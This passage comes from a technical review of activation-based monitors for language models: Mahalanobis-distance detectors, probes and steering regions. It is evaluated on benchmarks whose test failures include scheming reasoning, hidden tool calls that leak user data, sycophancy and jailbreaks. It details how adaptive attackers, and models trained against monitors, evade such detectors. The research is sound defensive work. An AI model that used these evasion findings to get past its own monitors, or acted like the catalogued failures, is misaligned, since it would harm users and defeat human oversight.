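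The reference sets also differ. Image researchers have one feature vector per image and class labels, which let them use a mean for each class instead of a single mean. A developer collecting examples of good assistant behavior usually has no natural classes and gets thousands of activations from a single response. The developer could cluster the examples by topic, but would then also have to choose the number of clusters.

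The most serious mismatch is in how the benchmarks score detections. Flagging an image from another dataset counts as correct regardless of how the network handles it. Li and colleagues point out that this is often the wrong goal even for images, because a hospital that buys a new scanner wants its classifier to keep working, not to flag every scan. Applied to an assistant, the same rule would count it as a success when the monitor flags a well-answered question in Swahili or stays silent during a fluent lie in familiar English.

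## Language-model tests: does an unusual activation mean unintended behavior?

Researchers testing language models can label each case by what the model did, and then check whether a distance score flags unintended behavior or only unfamiliar text. So far, the score has helped detect some failures and missed others almost completely. It also rises more for a harmless change of language than for a lie. The main evidence is Misalignment Out Of Distribution (MOOD), a benchmark that Feng and colleagues published in May 2026.

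### Seven failures kept out of training

It is hard to test a monitor on unforeseen failures because developers have already trained the available safety classifiers on huge collections of known ones. A failure that looks new to a researcher may be in the classifier's training data. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own monitors on a deliberately narrow set of 85,164 conversations. They took prompts from a public dataset, generated replies with varying degrees of harmful intent, and used a language model to sort the results into safe and unsafe. They kept seven kinds of failure out of this set:

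- Jailbreaks, in which the assistant answers a disguised harmful request, such as one written in a simple cipher.
- Missing tools, in which the assistant uses a tool that doesn't exist or reports success after a tool returns an error.
- Hidden tool use, in which the assistant secretly makes an extra call. In one example, a user asks whether 17 is prime, and the assistant also emails the user's data to someone else.
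- Insecure code, in which the assistant writes a program with a security hole.
- Scheming, in which the assistant's written reasoning contains a harmful plan and a wish to avoid detection.
- Extreme sycophancy, in which the assistant flatters the user instead of giving a truthful answer.
- Controlling replies, in which the assistant subtly pushes the user toward harmful choices.

For scheming, sycophancy and controlling replies, the prompts come from the same source as the training prompts, so only the replies are new. For the other four failures, the prompts are unfamiliar too. To check whether examples of the failures had leaked into the training data, Feng and colleagues had a language model search samples of it for each failure. The model flagged matches in 7.8% of the classifier's training conversations for controlling replies and in less than 3% for each of the others. Feng and colleagues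 attribute most of these matches to the model's mistakes.

Their basic monitor is a guard model, a language model that they fine-tuned to score how likely a conversation is to be unsafe. They also recorded the guard model's final-layer activation at the last token of each safe training conversation, fitted one Gaussian to these activations, and added the Mahalanobis distance to the guard's score:

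combined score = guard score + w × distance

They chose the largest weight w that did not reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. They then set the threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate on 2,160 familiar safe conversations. They did not use the seven held-out failures to choose either value.

### What the distance adds

This table gives the recall at that threshold for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B. The last column adds the conversation's perplexity under a model that Feng and colleagues fine-tuned on safe conversations.

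| Test set | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
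| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Average | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The published averages include the familiar unsafe conversations. For the seven held-out failures alone, the averages are 31.3%, 38.1% and 39.2%. Jailbreaks and scheming account for about 60% of the improvement from adding the distance.

The relative gains are largest where recall stays close to zero. Recall on missing tools more than quadruples, but the monitor still misses 97% of cases. Flagging 1% of conversations at random would give a recall of 1%, so the 1.8% recall on insecure code is barely better than chance. Adding perplexity makes the monitor worse at detecting tool deception. Perplexity is an average over the whole conversation, and a false report of success contains only a few surprising tokens.

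The improvement is also smaller when the developer accepts fewer false alarms. In a separate comparison at several thresholds, adding the distance raised average recall by 1.2 percentage points at an FPR of 0.5% and by 12.2 points at an FPR of 2%.

The guard model had already learned from labeled safe and unsafe conversations. When Feng and colleagues took the last-token activations from the original pretrained Gemma instead of the guard model, average recall was 39.4%, only 0.6 points higher than without the distance. This is the most discouraging result for anyone hoping to reuse steering statistics, because those statistics come from the assistant's own activations. The assistant's safety training may make those activations more informative than the pretrained model's, but the comparison covers only the pretrained and guard models. The benchmark results also combine the distance with a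 guard model, while a developer who reused a steering region would start with the distance alone.

Labeled examples of a related failure can help much more than the distance. After Feng and colleagues added hidden tool use to the guard model's training data, its recall on missing tools was 28.4%, compared with 2.7% for the distance. But the distance caught 64.7% of jailbreaks without examples of any of the seven failures, while a guard model trained on the other six caught 61.2%. Adding detectors can also take less compute than using a larger model. With both the distance and perplexity, a monitor built on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had an average recall of 36.7%, slightly above the 36.0% of a 32-billion-parameter guard alone.

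### On and off the safe-unsafe axis

To understand the uneven results, Feng and colleagues used PCA to plot the activations of the Qwen2.5-32B guard model. Familiar conversations, both safe and unsafe, lay mostly along one line, which they call the safe-unsafe axis. Sycophantic and controlling replies also lay along this line, while tool deception and insecure code lay far from it. They explain that the distance adds little when activations already resemble familiar ones and more when they lie off the axis.

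This fits the relative gains better than the absolute ones. On this model, adding the distance raised recall on sycophancy from 55.7% to 62.2%, a relative gain of about 12%. Recall on hidden tool use rose from 0.0% to 0.4%, an infinite relative gain, but the monitor still flags hidden tool use less often than it flags ordinary safe conversations.

It's odd that the monitor misses almost all tool deception if the activations are so far from familiar ones. One possible reason is that the monitor adds the distance to the guard model's score. Suppose the guard model gives an ordinary safe conversation a score of −2 and a false tool report a score of −6, because it assigns the tool report a higher probability of being safe. The distance then has to add 4 more points for the tool report than for the safe conversation to make their combined scores equal. A developer could avoid this by giving the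 distance its own threshold and raising an alarm when either score is too high. The difference in activations may also be diluted across thousands of coordinates, which a two-dimensional plot doesn't show.

The plot also doesn't show that lying moved the activations. The tool conversations contain function definitions and error messages, and this format could explain much of their position. A researcher could check by scoring conversations in which the assistant honestly reports the same errors. If those are just as far from the axis, the distance reflects the format. MOOD doesn't allow this check, because its only harmless unfamiliar conversations are in Swahili.

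### Harmless Swahili and the reference set

Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. With the Mahalanobis distance added, the monitor flagged 98.4% of them but only 2.7% of the missing-tool failures. The distance therefore responded far more to the language than to the deception.

They then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference set for the distance. The share of Swahili conversations flagged fell to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%. They argue that developers can deal with harmless anomalies by checking them and adding them to the data.

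So few examples can have a large effect because covariance is very sensitive to extreme points. Suppose a group makes up a share p of the enlarged reference set, and its mean was D standard deviations from the old mean. If the group has the same internal covariance as the rest, its squared distance from the new mean is

(1 − p)²D² / (1 + p(1 − p)D²)

With 20 examples in a set of 10,000, p is 0.002. A group 50 standard deviations away ends up about 20 away, while a group 5 standard deviations away moves only to 4.9. The large drop in false alarms therefore suggests that the Swahili activations had been extremely far away.

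The additions also make harmful Swahili conversations look more normal if those conversations share the same shift. The unchanged recall of 44.8% doesn't rule this out, because it was measured on the original failure sets, which are mainly in English. A developer should test the monitor on harmful Swahili conversations before relying on it for Swahili users.

Feng and colleagues did not steer a model, so the effect of such additions on steering is an inference. With In-Distribution Steering, a wider region can permit a larger push. Suppose the first coordinate measures the wanted behavior and has a variance of 1, and the second measures language and has a variance of 0.01. The steering vector is (1, 0.2), and the region extends 2 units from the mean in Mahalanobis distance. Starting from the mean, the largest allowed α is 0.89. If 0.2% of the reference set then comes from a group 50 standard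 deviations away in the language coordinate, the variance of that coordinate rises to 0.06 and the largest α rises to 1.55. An English prompt could then be pushed 3.1 of the original standard deviations along the language coordinate, up from 1.8.

The additions could also improve steering for Swahili speakers, because without them the method may be unable to bring a Swahili activation into the region. Whether to widen the region therefore depends on what the developer wants from steering.

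The two uses can also conflict more directly. Suppose a developer steers an assistant toward short answers, and the monitor flags a long answer that turns out to be harmless. It is reasonable to add that answer to the monitor's reference set, because answers like it don't need an alarm, but adding it to the steering examples would make long answers part of the target. The developer should therefore keep separate reference sets once reviewers start clearing alarms. Separate sets are easy to maintain because the mean and covariance can be computed from the number of examples and the running sums of x and xxᵀ. The developer can add a new example to the totals for one use and not the other.

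### Right answers from the wrong rule

MOOD tests whether a monitor catches bad replies. Other work tests whether a monitor can detect when a model has switched to a different way of producing answers, even when the answers are correct. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. In the sentiment task, Bob calls a review positive if it contains any of 2,000 positive words. In natural-language inference, which asks whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, Bob looks for words such as "not" and "never".

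Mallen and colleagues trained probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, combined the probes' outputs into one vector per question, and fitted a Gaussian to these vectors. They then used Mahalanobis distance to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. The best probes gave an average AUROC of 0.95. For natural-language inference, the AUROC ranged from 0.92 to 0.99 depending on the probe.

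These results were probably too optimistic about detecting a change of rule, because a detector could succeed by recognizing the name. Johnston and colleagues repeated the experiment with 16 names for each character. They fitted detectors to easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with 12 different names of each kind. Detection by Mahalanobis distance got worse on most tasks. This table gives the AUROC averaged over all the detectors they tried, including ones that do not use a covariance matrix:

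| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Natural-language inference | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

For the Mahalanobis distance on activations alone, the average over tasks was 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama.

Detection was near chance for natural-language inference on Llama, but Llama had not learned to behave differently for the two characters on the test questions, so there was no difference in behavior to detect. Sentiment is better evidence that detection can fail, because the models had clearly learned Bob's rule and detection was still close to chance on average. The best detector for each model reached an AUROC of about 0.75, but a developer without examples of the faulty behavior would not know which detector to choose.

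Johnston and colleagues also split the questions by whether Alice and Bob would give the same answer. The Mahalanobis distance worked slightly better when the answers agreed than when they differed, with AUROCs of 0.828 and 0.790 on Mistral. It was therefore detecting the character or the rule more than the wrong answer. When the faulty rule gives a right answer, an alarm is false for someone looking for wrong answers, but correct by the Alignment Research Center's standard.

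Replacing the covariance matrix would probably not have helped much. Across datasets and layers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of a detector that compares each activation with its nearest neighbors. Detectors based on which parts of the model influenced the answer correlated less, at 0.60, and sometimes did modestly better than chance where activation-based detectors failed. However, they were worse overall, and simple combinations of the two kinds of signal did not help.

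### Following a reply token by token

A monitor that reads only the prompt can miss a jailbreak that becomes obvious once the model starts answering. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, fitted one Gaussian to activations on 8,000 benign instructions and another to activations on 10,000 malicious ones, with shrinkage in both. For each new token, they computed

risk = (squared distance to benign) − (squared distance to malicious)

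Activations for jailbreaks often lay in the benign region at the end of the prompt, then moved toward the malicious region as the model wrote its reply. This shift took more than 37 tokens on average in Llama-2-7B but happened almost immediately in Vicuna-7B. In-Distribution Steering fits its region at the last prompt token, which may therefore be too early to detect such attacks.

Risk scores for single tokens are noisy, so TrajGuard averages the risk over the last eight tokens and over eight layers, then smooths the result over time. If the score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, TrajGuard pauses generation and has a language model check whether the text is unsafe. If it is judged unsafe, the reply ends; otherwise, TrajGuard resets the score and the reply continues.

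Liu and colleagues tested TrajGuard against 12 kinds of jailbreak on four open models. Without a defense, the average attack success rate ranged from 52% to 75% depending on the model. With TrajGuard, it ranged from 2% to 10%, an average defense rate of about 95%.

Those figures are for the whole system, including the language-model judge. On harmless requests, the false positive rate was 18.4% when the distance score alone could stop a reply and 1.0% when the judge had to confirm the decision. Running the judge every 40 tokens, instead of using the distance score to decide when to run it, also gave 1.0% but added about 750 milliseconds per reply, compared with 190 for the full system.

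The distance score also reacted to harmless but sensitive topics, triggering an average of 0.47 judge calls per request on safe questions designed to resemble unsafe ones, compared with 0.06 on general instructions. Liu and colleagues expect that specialized fields such as medicine and law may require new reference data.

TrajGuard's score contains more information than an ordinary steering region because it uses malicious examples. If the two Gaussians have the same covariance Σ, the quadratic terms cancel and

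risk = 2(μ_malicious − μ_benign)ᵀΣ⁻¹h + constant

This is a linear probe, so it could miss a failure unlike any of the malicious examples. A developer who has computed a difference-of-means steering vector already has the examples needed to fit both Gaussians.

### Strange requests and separate clusters

Researchers tested covariance-based rejection on language models well before MOOD. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic fitted a mean and covariance to activations on ordinary requests for help, then tried to recognize harmful requests by their distance from that distribution. The experiment classified prompts, so detecting a harmful request counted as a success regardless of how the assistant would have answered it.

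They used a modified score that subtracts a second distance, computed with only the variances of the individual coordinates:

score = (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) − (x − μ)ᵀD⁻¹(x − μ)

Here D is Σ with its off-diagonal entries set to zero. The subtraction emphasizes unusual combinations of coordinates. In the earlier two-dimensional example with a covariance of 0.8, the point (2, −2) scores 40 − 8 = 32, and (2, 2) scores 4.4 − 8 = −3.6. But (10, 10) scores −89, even though its ordinary Mahalanobis distance from the mean is 10.5. The mean scores 0, so the modified score ranks this extreme activation as more normal than the mean. Johnston and colleagues found in preliminary tests that a version of the score did worse than the ordinary distance.

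In the Anthropic experiment, as in MOOD, a little information about the failure improved detection more than using a much larger model. Without harmful examples, the best AUROC was about 0.85, using the middle layers of a 52-billion-parameter model. Ten harmful examples raised it to 0.94, and a 13-million-parameter model reached 0.86 with the same number.

Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022), in *RAINPROOF*, plotted activations from translation models and found several separate clusters. Using a single Gaussian as the reference region therefore has the same weakness here as on images from many classes, and text generation has no class labels for fitting a separate Gaussian to each class.

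A monitor can instead measure how close a new prompt is to its nearest acceptable examples, which doesn't require the acceptable prompts to form one ellipsoid. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) computes nearest-neighbor statistics for acceptable prompts and learns which values are normal. It reports state-of-the-art results on 18 safety benchmarks without training on harmful examples, and up to 40 times fewer false positives than specialized safety models. This is good evidence that acceptable examples alone can support a useful prompt filter, but it isn't evidence for using one covariance matrix, and it covers only prompts.

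Darrin and colleagues also measured whether filtering out unfamiliar text improved the translations that remained. They set the Mahalanobis threshold to reject 20% of familiar text and scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. When a model received a language it wasn't built for, such as Catalan instead of Spanish, translations averaged 18.3 BLEU, and the filter rejected 60% of the text. When the language was right but the subject was new, such as medicine or parliamentary debate, translations averaged 43.3, close to the 46.9 on familiar text. The filter rejected 63% of this text, and translations of the rest averaged 43.1.

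## Tests against adversaries who know the detector

MOOD does not include failures designed to get past the monitor. An adaptive adversary is an attacker who knows how the detector works and designs attacks to evade it. Several detectors that catch most ordinary jailbreaks catch almost none from such an attacker. If steering and monitoring use the same statistics, one attack may defeat both.

### Room inside the acceptable region

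The Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations over all coordinates, so a threshold limits only their total. Suppose a model has 4,096 independent coordinates per activation, each measured in its own standard deviations. An ordinary activation differs from the mean by about 1 in each coordinate, for a squared distance of about 4,096. An activation that matches the mean in 4,095 coordinates and is 64 standard deviations from it in the last one has the same squared distance, because 64² = 4,096. The monitor would rate this activation as typical, although no ordinary input is likely to produce it.

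An accidental shift goes undetected only if it is small, because the other coordinates vary as usual and use up most of the deviation the detector allows. An adversary who can also keep the other coordinates unusually close to their averages can hide a shift several times larger.

This arithmetic doesn't show that an attacker can reach such a state. Attackers usually control only the text, and there may be no text that produces a given activation. But a harmful computation may not need an extreme state. The acceptable region covers everything the model does on acceptable inputs, such as agreeing to help, explaining chemistry and writing persuasive emails, and a harmful answer may be just a combination of these behaviors.

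*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) cites work in which attackers evaded Mahalanobis detectors on raw language-model activations. The model itself can also be the adversary, since it can learn to avoid detection when trained against an activation monitor.

### From 100% to 0% on images

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) measured how much an adversary's knowledge matters. Borji altered small photographs so heavily that people could hardly recognize them, but a classifier still gave them their original labels with almost full confidence. Five people in a pilot study identified only 8% of the most heavily altered images. Detectors based on the classifier's confidence flagged none of the altered images, while a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance flagged all of them at a threshold that also flagged 5% of ordinary photographs.

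Borji then produced images designed to evade the distance detector. They were just as heavily altered, and the classifier still gave at least 99% of them the original label, but the detector flagged none. A second detector, fitted to separate photographs, also flagged none. Two large samples of ordinary photographs have nearly the same mean and covariance, so a developer gains little by keeping the fitting data secret or refitting the matrix on new data. An adversary who targeted detectors at two layers also evaded both.

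A detector with a separate covariance matrix for each class failed like the others once its threshold was set on images that had not been used to fit it. It had seemed to resist at first, but its original threshold came from the same images that Borji had used to fit it, and at that threshold it flagged 77% of new ordinary photographs.

Results on language models are more mixed than those on images. Text may be harder to adapt, because an attacker can adjust every pixel of an image slightly but has to change text in whole tokens.

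### When detection and correction share a region

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) uses one learned region both to monitor a model and to steer it. The method, SaP, computes features f from an activation and learns a set of linear inequalities, φₖᵀf ≤ ξₖ, that safe activations should satisfy. An activation that violates any of them counts as unsafe, and steering moves it to a nearby point that satisfies them all. On three models, this steering reduced the success of nine kinds of attack and preserved general knowledge.

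Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested SaP's detector in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. It caught 73% of ordinary attacks of one kind, but none from an adversary who knew the detector. They explain that an activation can satisfy every inequality and still vary a lot.

They didn't test SaP's steering against this adversary, but it has the same weakness, because it doesn't change activations that are already inside the region. The steering might still have stopped some of the attacks, since the activations could leave the region while the model was writing its reply.

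Researchers have tested both the monitoring and the steering in *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). JBShield computes two directions from 30 benign, 30 harmful and 30 jailbreak prompts. For the "toxic" direction, it pairs harmful prompts with benign ones, subtracts the activations, and takes the top eigenvector of the differences' second-moment matrix. It computes the "jailbreak" direction the same way from jailbreak and harmful prompts. To score a new prompt, it subtracts the mean benign activation from the prompt's activation and computes the cosine similarity with the toxic direction. It does the same with the mean harmful activation and the jailbreak direction, and flags the prompt if both similarities exceed their thresholds. To steer the model, it adds the toxic direction, which should make the model more sensitive to harmful content, and subtracts the jailbreak direction.

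JBShield detected nine kinds of jailbreak with an average F1 of 0.94, and its correction cut their average success rate from 61% to 2%. Derya and Sunar then tested it on Llama-3-8B against an adversary who knew how it worked. In the strongest of their five main settings, the adversary found a candidate prompt for 88 of 100 harmful requests. The attack passed the detector and got a harmful answer for 47 of those 88 requests (53.4%), and for 27 (30.7%) when the correction was also in place. After JBShield was recalibrated with 10 to 50 examples of each kind, attacks still defeated detection in 43.6% to 64.1% of cases and the system with correction in 26.4% to 38.0%, depending on the number of examples.

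JBShield raises an alarm only if a prompt's jailbreak score and toxic score are both above the threshold. In the main settings, every attack prompt had a jailbreak score above the threshold, but almost none had a toxic score above it. An alarm on either score alone would have caught these prompts, but a developer would first have to measure how many harmless prompts have a high jailbreak score.

The correction still helped, perhaps because each half depends on its own score, so the half that subtracts the jailbreak direction could still act when the other half did not. But it was far from an independent second defense. In the original tests, about one in 30 of the attacks that usually succeeded still did so with the correction. At that rate, one or two of the 47 would have remained instead of 27. The comparison is rough because the attacks and models differ.

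### Shared failure with one covariance matrix

With a conceptor, anyone who passes the monitor is guaranteed to get past most of the steering too. Along a principal direction that the conceptor C multiplies by γ, a component of size z in the activation x adds (1 − γ)z² to the monitoring score and (1 − γ)²z² to the squared length of the edit. Since (1 − γ)² is never larger than 1 − γ,

‖x − Cx‖² ≤ xᵀ(I − C)x

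The left-hand side is the squared size of the steering edit, and the right-hand side is the monitoring score, so an activation with a low score gets only a small edit. This exact bound doesn't apply to a monitor with a different λ, but such a monitor would still give the most weight to the directions in which the reference set varies least.

In-Distribution Steering has a narrower blind spot. It pushes an activation toward the far edge of the region even if the activation is already inside, so an activation that passes the monitor is usually still steered. Only an activation already at the far edge gets no push and raises no alarm.

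A developer can avoid this dependence by steering without a detector. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) protects AI agents from instructions hidden in tool outputs. It subtracts a fixed direction from the activation at every token of those outputs, whether or not they contain an attack, so an adversary has no detection decision to evade. On OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, an adversary who knew the exact direction and strength succeeded against the defense in 2 of 52 cases, compared with 26 of 52 for plain injections without the defense. An automated attacker that kept rewriting its text against the live agent succeeded 17.5% of the time, down from 67.3%.

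CounterSteer works poorly against attacks that leave the agent's legitimate tool call in place but change one of its arguments, such as the recipient of a payment. After trying up to 24 wordings per case, an attacker succeeded in 13 of 18 cases, compared with 18 of 18 without the defense. Russinovich could read the model's decision to use the attacker's argument only as the model wrote that argument, which comes after the retrieved text that CounterSteer steers. Steering the retrieved text may therefore be too early to prevent this failure.

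Steering everything can also make a model less useful. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, a 2026 paper on controlling refusal, constant steering toward refusal made a model refuse 86% of harmless prompts that merely sounded dangerous. When the model was steered only if a detector fired, the rate was 12%, the same as without steering. But these prompts resembled the detector's training data. On harder harmless prompts, the model refused 46.3% with detector-triggered steering and 47.5% with a simpler system that refused whenever the detector fired. Steering instead of refusing outright therefore prevented almost none of the refusals caused by the detector's false alarms. CounterSteer limits the loss of usefulness by steering only retrieved material, and agents kept 93% to 100% of their normal task performance on its main benchmark.

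### Fifteen similarities to the refusal direction

After defeating JBShield, Derya and Sunar built a detector called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). At layers 18, 25 and 32 of Llama-3-8B, they compute a refusal direction, which is the mean activation on harmful prompts minus the mean on harmless ones. For a new prompt, RTV computes the cosine similarity between the activation at each of the last five tokens and the refusal direction at each layer. It keeps the Mahalanobis distance but applies it to these 15 similarities instead.

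Derya and Sunar fit one mean and covariance to these numbers for 100 harmless prompts and another for 100 harmful prompts, both with shrinkage. RTV scores a new prompt by its distance from the nearer group, so it flags prompts that resemble neither. An openly harmful prompt raises no alarm, which is presumably acceptable because the model will refuse it anyway. With 15 coordinates, the covariance matrix has only 120 distinct entries, and 20 prompts of each kind were enough to catch at least 97% of the attacks aimed at JBShield.

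With the full reference sets, the AUROC on those attacks was 0.99. Recall was 100% at a 5% false positive rate and 81.1% at 1%. The 81.1% figure is imprecise because the test used only 200 acceptable prompts, so two of them determine that threshold. RTV also caught every test prompt from five of nine standard kinds of jailbreak without having seen examples of any. It caught only 58% of prompts from PAIR, which read like ordinary fluent text.

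An adversary who knew RTV's directions, statistics and threshold succeeded on 7 of 100 requests, using 13 times as many optimization steps as against JBShield. With so few requests, the true success rate could plausibly be between 3% and 14%.

Derya and Sunar attribute this resistance to a conflict between the attacker's two aims. Suppressing refusal changes the activations' similarity to the refusal direction, but to look harmless, the attacker has to keep the 15 similarities near their usual values for harmless prompts.

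There is little evidence for this conflict. In two tests totaling 200 requests, the attacker suppressed refusal about 95% of the time, and all 11 prompts that passed RTV also got a harmful answer. The tests show that passing RTV is hard, but not that suppressing refusal makes it hard.

Derya and Sunar also report similarities with puzzling signs, positive for harmless prompts and negative for harmful ones. The refusal direction points from the harmless mean toward the harmful mean, so harmful prompts should on average lie further along it. Suppressing refusal should also make an activation look more harmless, in which case the two aims would not conflict. The difficulty may instead come from having to match typical values at several layers and positions at once.

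The test covers one model and one type of attacker, who adds text to a prompt and has at most 600 optimization steps. Most attempts used most of those steps, so an attacker with more steps might do better. Derya and Sunar also leave open how well RTV would work against an attacker with more direct control over the model's internal inputs.

RTV's acceptable region is large despite its few coordinates, because the activation can vary in thousands of directions without changing the 15 similarities. The method works only if harmful compliance reliably changes those similarities. Its mean and covariance can't directly define a steering region because they describe similarities rather than activations. A developer could use the same refusal directions for steering and monitoring, since adding one to the activations makes a model refuse, but would have to compute RTV's score before adding the direction.

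### Neighbor ranks across layers

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues propose a detector, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), that uses distance rankings instead of a covariance matrix. At each layer, it ranks 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts together by how close their activations are to the new prompt's, then averages the ranks of the ten nearest benign prompts. The average is 5.5 if these are also the ten nearest prompts overall, and each malicious prompt that ranks ahead of at least one of them raises it. An anomaly detector fitted to benign prompts flags unusual sequences of these averages across the layers.

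The table gives the results for adversaries who knew each detector. The thresholds were set for a false positive rate of about 5%. "Undetected harm" is the share of attacks that produced a harmful answer and evaded the detector.

| Detector | Recall, Llama-2-7B | Undetected harm, Llama-2-7B | Recall, Vicuna-7B | Undetected harm, Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect (similarity to a refusal vector) | 4% | 78% | 0% | 90% |
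| SaP (learned safe region) | 0% | 62% | 0% | 92% |
| HSF (classifier on the last layer) | 28% | 48% | 0% | 90% |
| GradSafe (comparison of gradients) | 12% | 50% | 0% | 81% |
| MTK (neighbor ranks) | 76% | 17% | 85% | 13% |

In 27 variants of the test on Llama-2-7B, undetected harm with MTK never exceeded 19%. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that imitating a benign prompt's neighbors at every layer is harder than imitating its features at one layer. Another possible reason is that ranks change in jumps, which ordinary optimization methods can't follow, so the adversary had to use approximations. A better search might find prompts that this one missed.

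An attacker may not need to search for a way past the detector. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) retested MTK on 12 published families of jailbreak, none adapted to the detector. With thresholds set on real users' prompts, MTK's average recall on four models ranged from 55% to 74% at a nominal 5% false positive rate, and from 13% to 37% at 1%. On Llama-3-8B, it caught 0.2% of one family at the 5% setting, although the AUROC for that family was 0.918.

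Tehabsim and colleagues then replaced 200 of the malicious reference prompts with examples resembling the missed family. Recall on that family rose to 100% on Llama-3-8B, while average recall on the other 11 families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral-7B, the same change lowered average recall on the other families from 47% to 10% and didn't improve recall on the targeted family. A developer who adds examples to catch one family of attacks should therefore retest all the others.

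### Separate layers, data and features

Monitoring more layers doesn't reliably stop an adversary who knows the detector. HiddenDetect combines several layers and still failed, as did Borji's detectors at two layers. In RTV's layer comparison, layer 18 alone caught 97.6% of the attacks aimed at JBShield, and all three layers together caught 100%. Nobody tested the single-layer version against an adversary who knew it, so the comparison doesn't show whether the extra layers help against one.

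There is better evidence for adding a monitor that uses different features. Tehabsim and colleagues also tested a perplexity filter, which doesn't compare activations with a reference set. At a nominal 1% false positive rate, it caught every prompt in the attack family that MTK had missed on Llama-3-8B. It did the same on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, where all the activation and gradient detectors caught essentially none at that setting. But its average recall over all 12 families was only 9% to 17%, because it misses fluent attacks. This makes it useful as a second monitor but not as a replacement for the first.

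A monitor could also use directions that aren't useful for steering. Russinovich rejected two directions that separated attacks from other text but did not change the model's behavior as required. An attack that defeated the steering wouldn't automatically evade a monitor that used one of these directions. This remains untested, and an adversary who knew about both the steering and the monitor could still try to defeat both.

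A second monitor also adds false alarms. Two monitors with a false positive rate of 1% each can together flag up to 2% of acceptable cases, so a developer who wants to keep the total at or below 1% has to set a stricter threshold on each and accept lower recall from each.

To decide whether the extra monitor is worthwhile, a developer should measure how often the same attack defeats both the steering and the monitor. For example, if steering fails on 10% of attacks and the monitor misses 20%, then 2% of attacks get through both when the failures are independent. But if the monitor misses every attack that defeats the steering, 10% get through both, and the monitor adds no protection.

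## Evidence from operation: alarms, shifting data and model updates

The activation monitors that companies describe using in live products are probes trained on labeled examples. Google DeepMind uses them in Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic's production defense against jailbreaks, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), runs a linear probe first and then a second stage that combines a probe with a separate classifier. The interpretability company Goodfire reports that the retailer Rakuten deployed probes to find personal data in text.

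No company appears to have published an account of a covariance-based detector monitoring a live language model. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) come closest in *AdaptiveGuard*, a study done with Transurban, a toll-road operator whose customer assistant runs on a language model. Their guard, a small GPT-2 model, classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. As in the image benchmarks, they measure the Mahalanobis distance from a prompt's activations in the guard to the nearest class mean, and treat a distant prompt as a new kind of attack. The detector caught 95.5% of test jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. The second figure would be much lower in live use, where jailbreaks are rare. The detector uses the guard's activations, so a developer couldn't reuse the assistant's steering statistics for it.

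Another test suggests that false alarms would be a problem. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) tests methods for detecting attempts to copy a model through its public interface. The Mahalanobis distance flagged 14.2% of harmless batches of traffic, compared with 0.3% for the best method, but it was also the most sensitive method when only 5% of a batch came from attackers. The distances were based on the meaning of the traffic and apparently not on the served model's activations.

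Results from trained probes don't show what recall or false positive rate a covariance monitor would have. But any monitor that reads activations needs a rule for combining scores across thousands of tokens and a threshold that works on real traffic, and it can become less accurate when the model changes.

### Short training prompts, long real ones

Checking every prompt with a second language model can double the cost of a service. The probes that Kramár and colleagues built cost less than a ten-thousandth as much because they reuse activations that Gemini has already computed. But probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones.

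To test this, they hid requests for help with cyberattacks in long stretches of harmless code, making prompts of up to about a million tokens. A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones. A 50-token request in a 900,000-token prompt contributes only one part in 18,000 to the average. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight, did little better. These are the results for long prompts:

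| Classifier | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens only | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe, highest average over ten neighboring tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 6.1% | 0.7% |

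Training on long prompts worked, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations didn't fit in the accelerators' memory. The probe with a ten-token window did almost as well after training on short prompts alone, and Kramár and colleagues chose it for further tests. It still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories. All these tests were on prompts, so they don't show whether a probe can detect a bad reply to an ordinary question.

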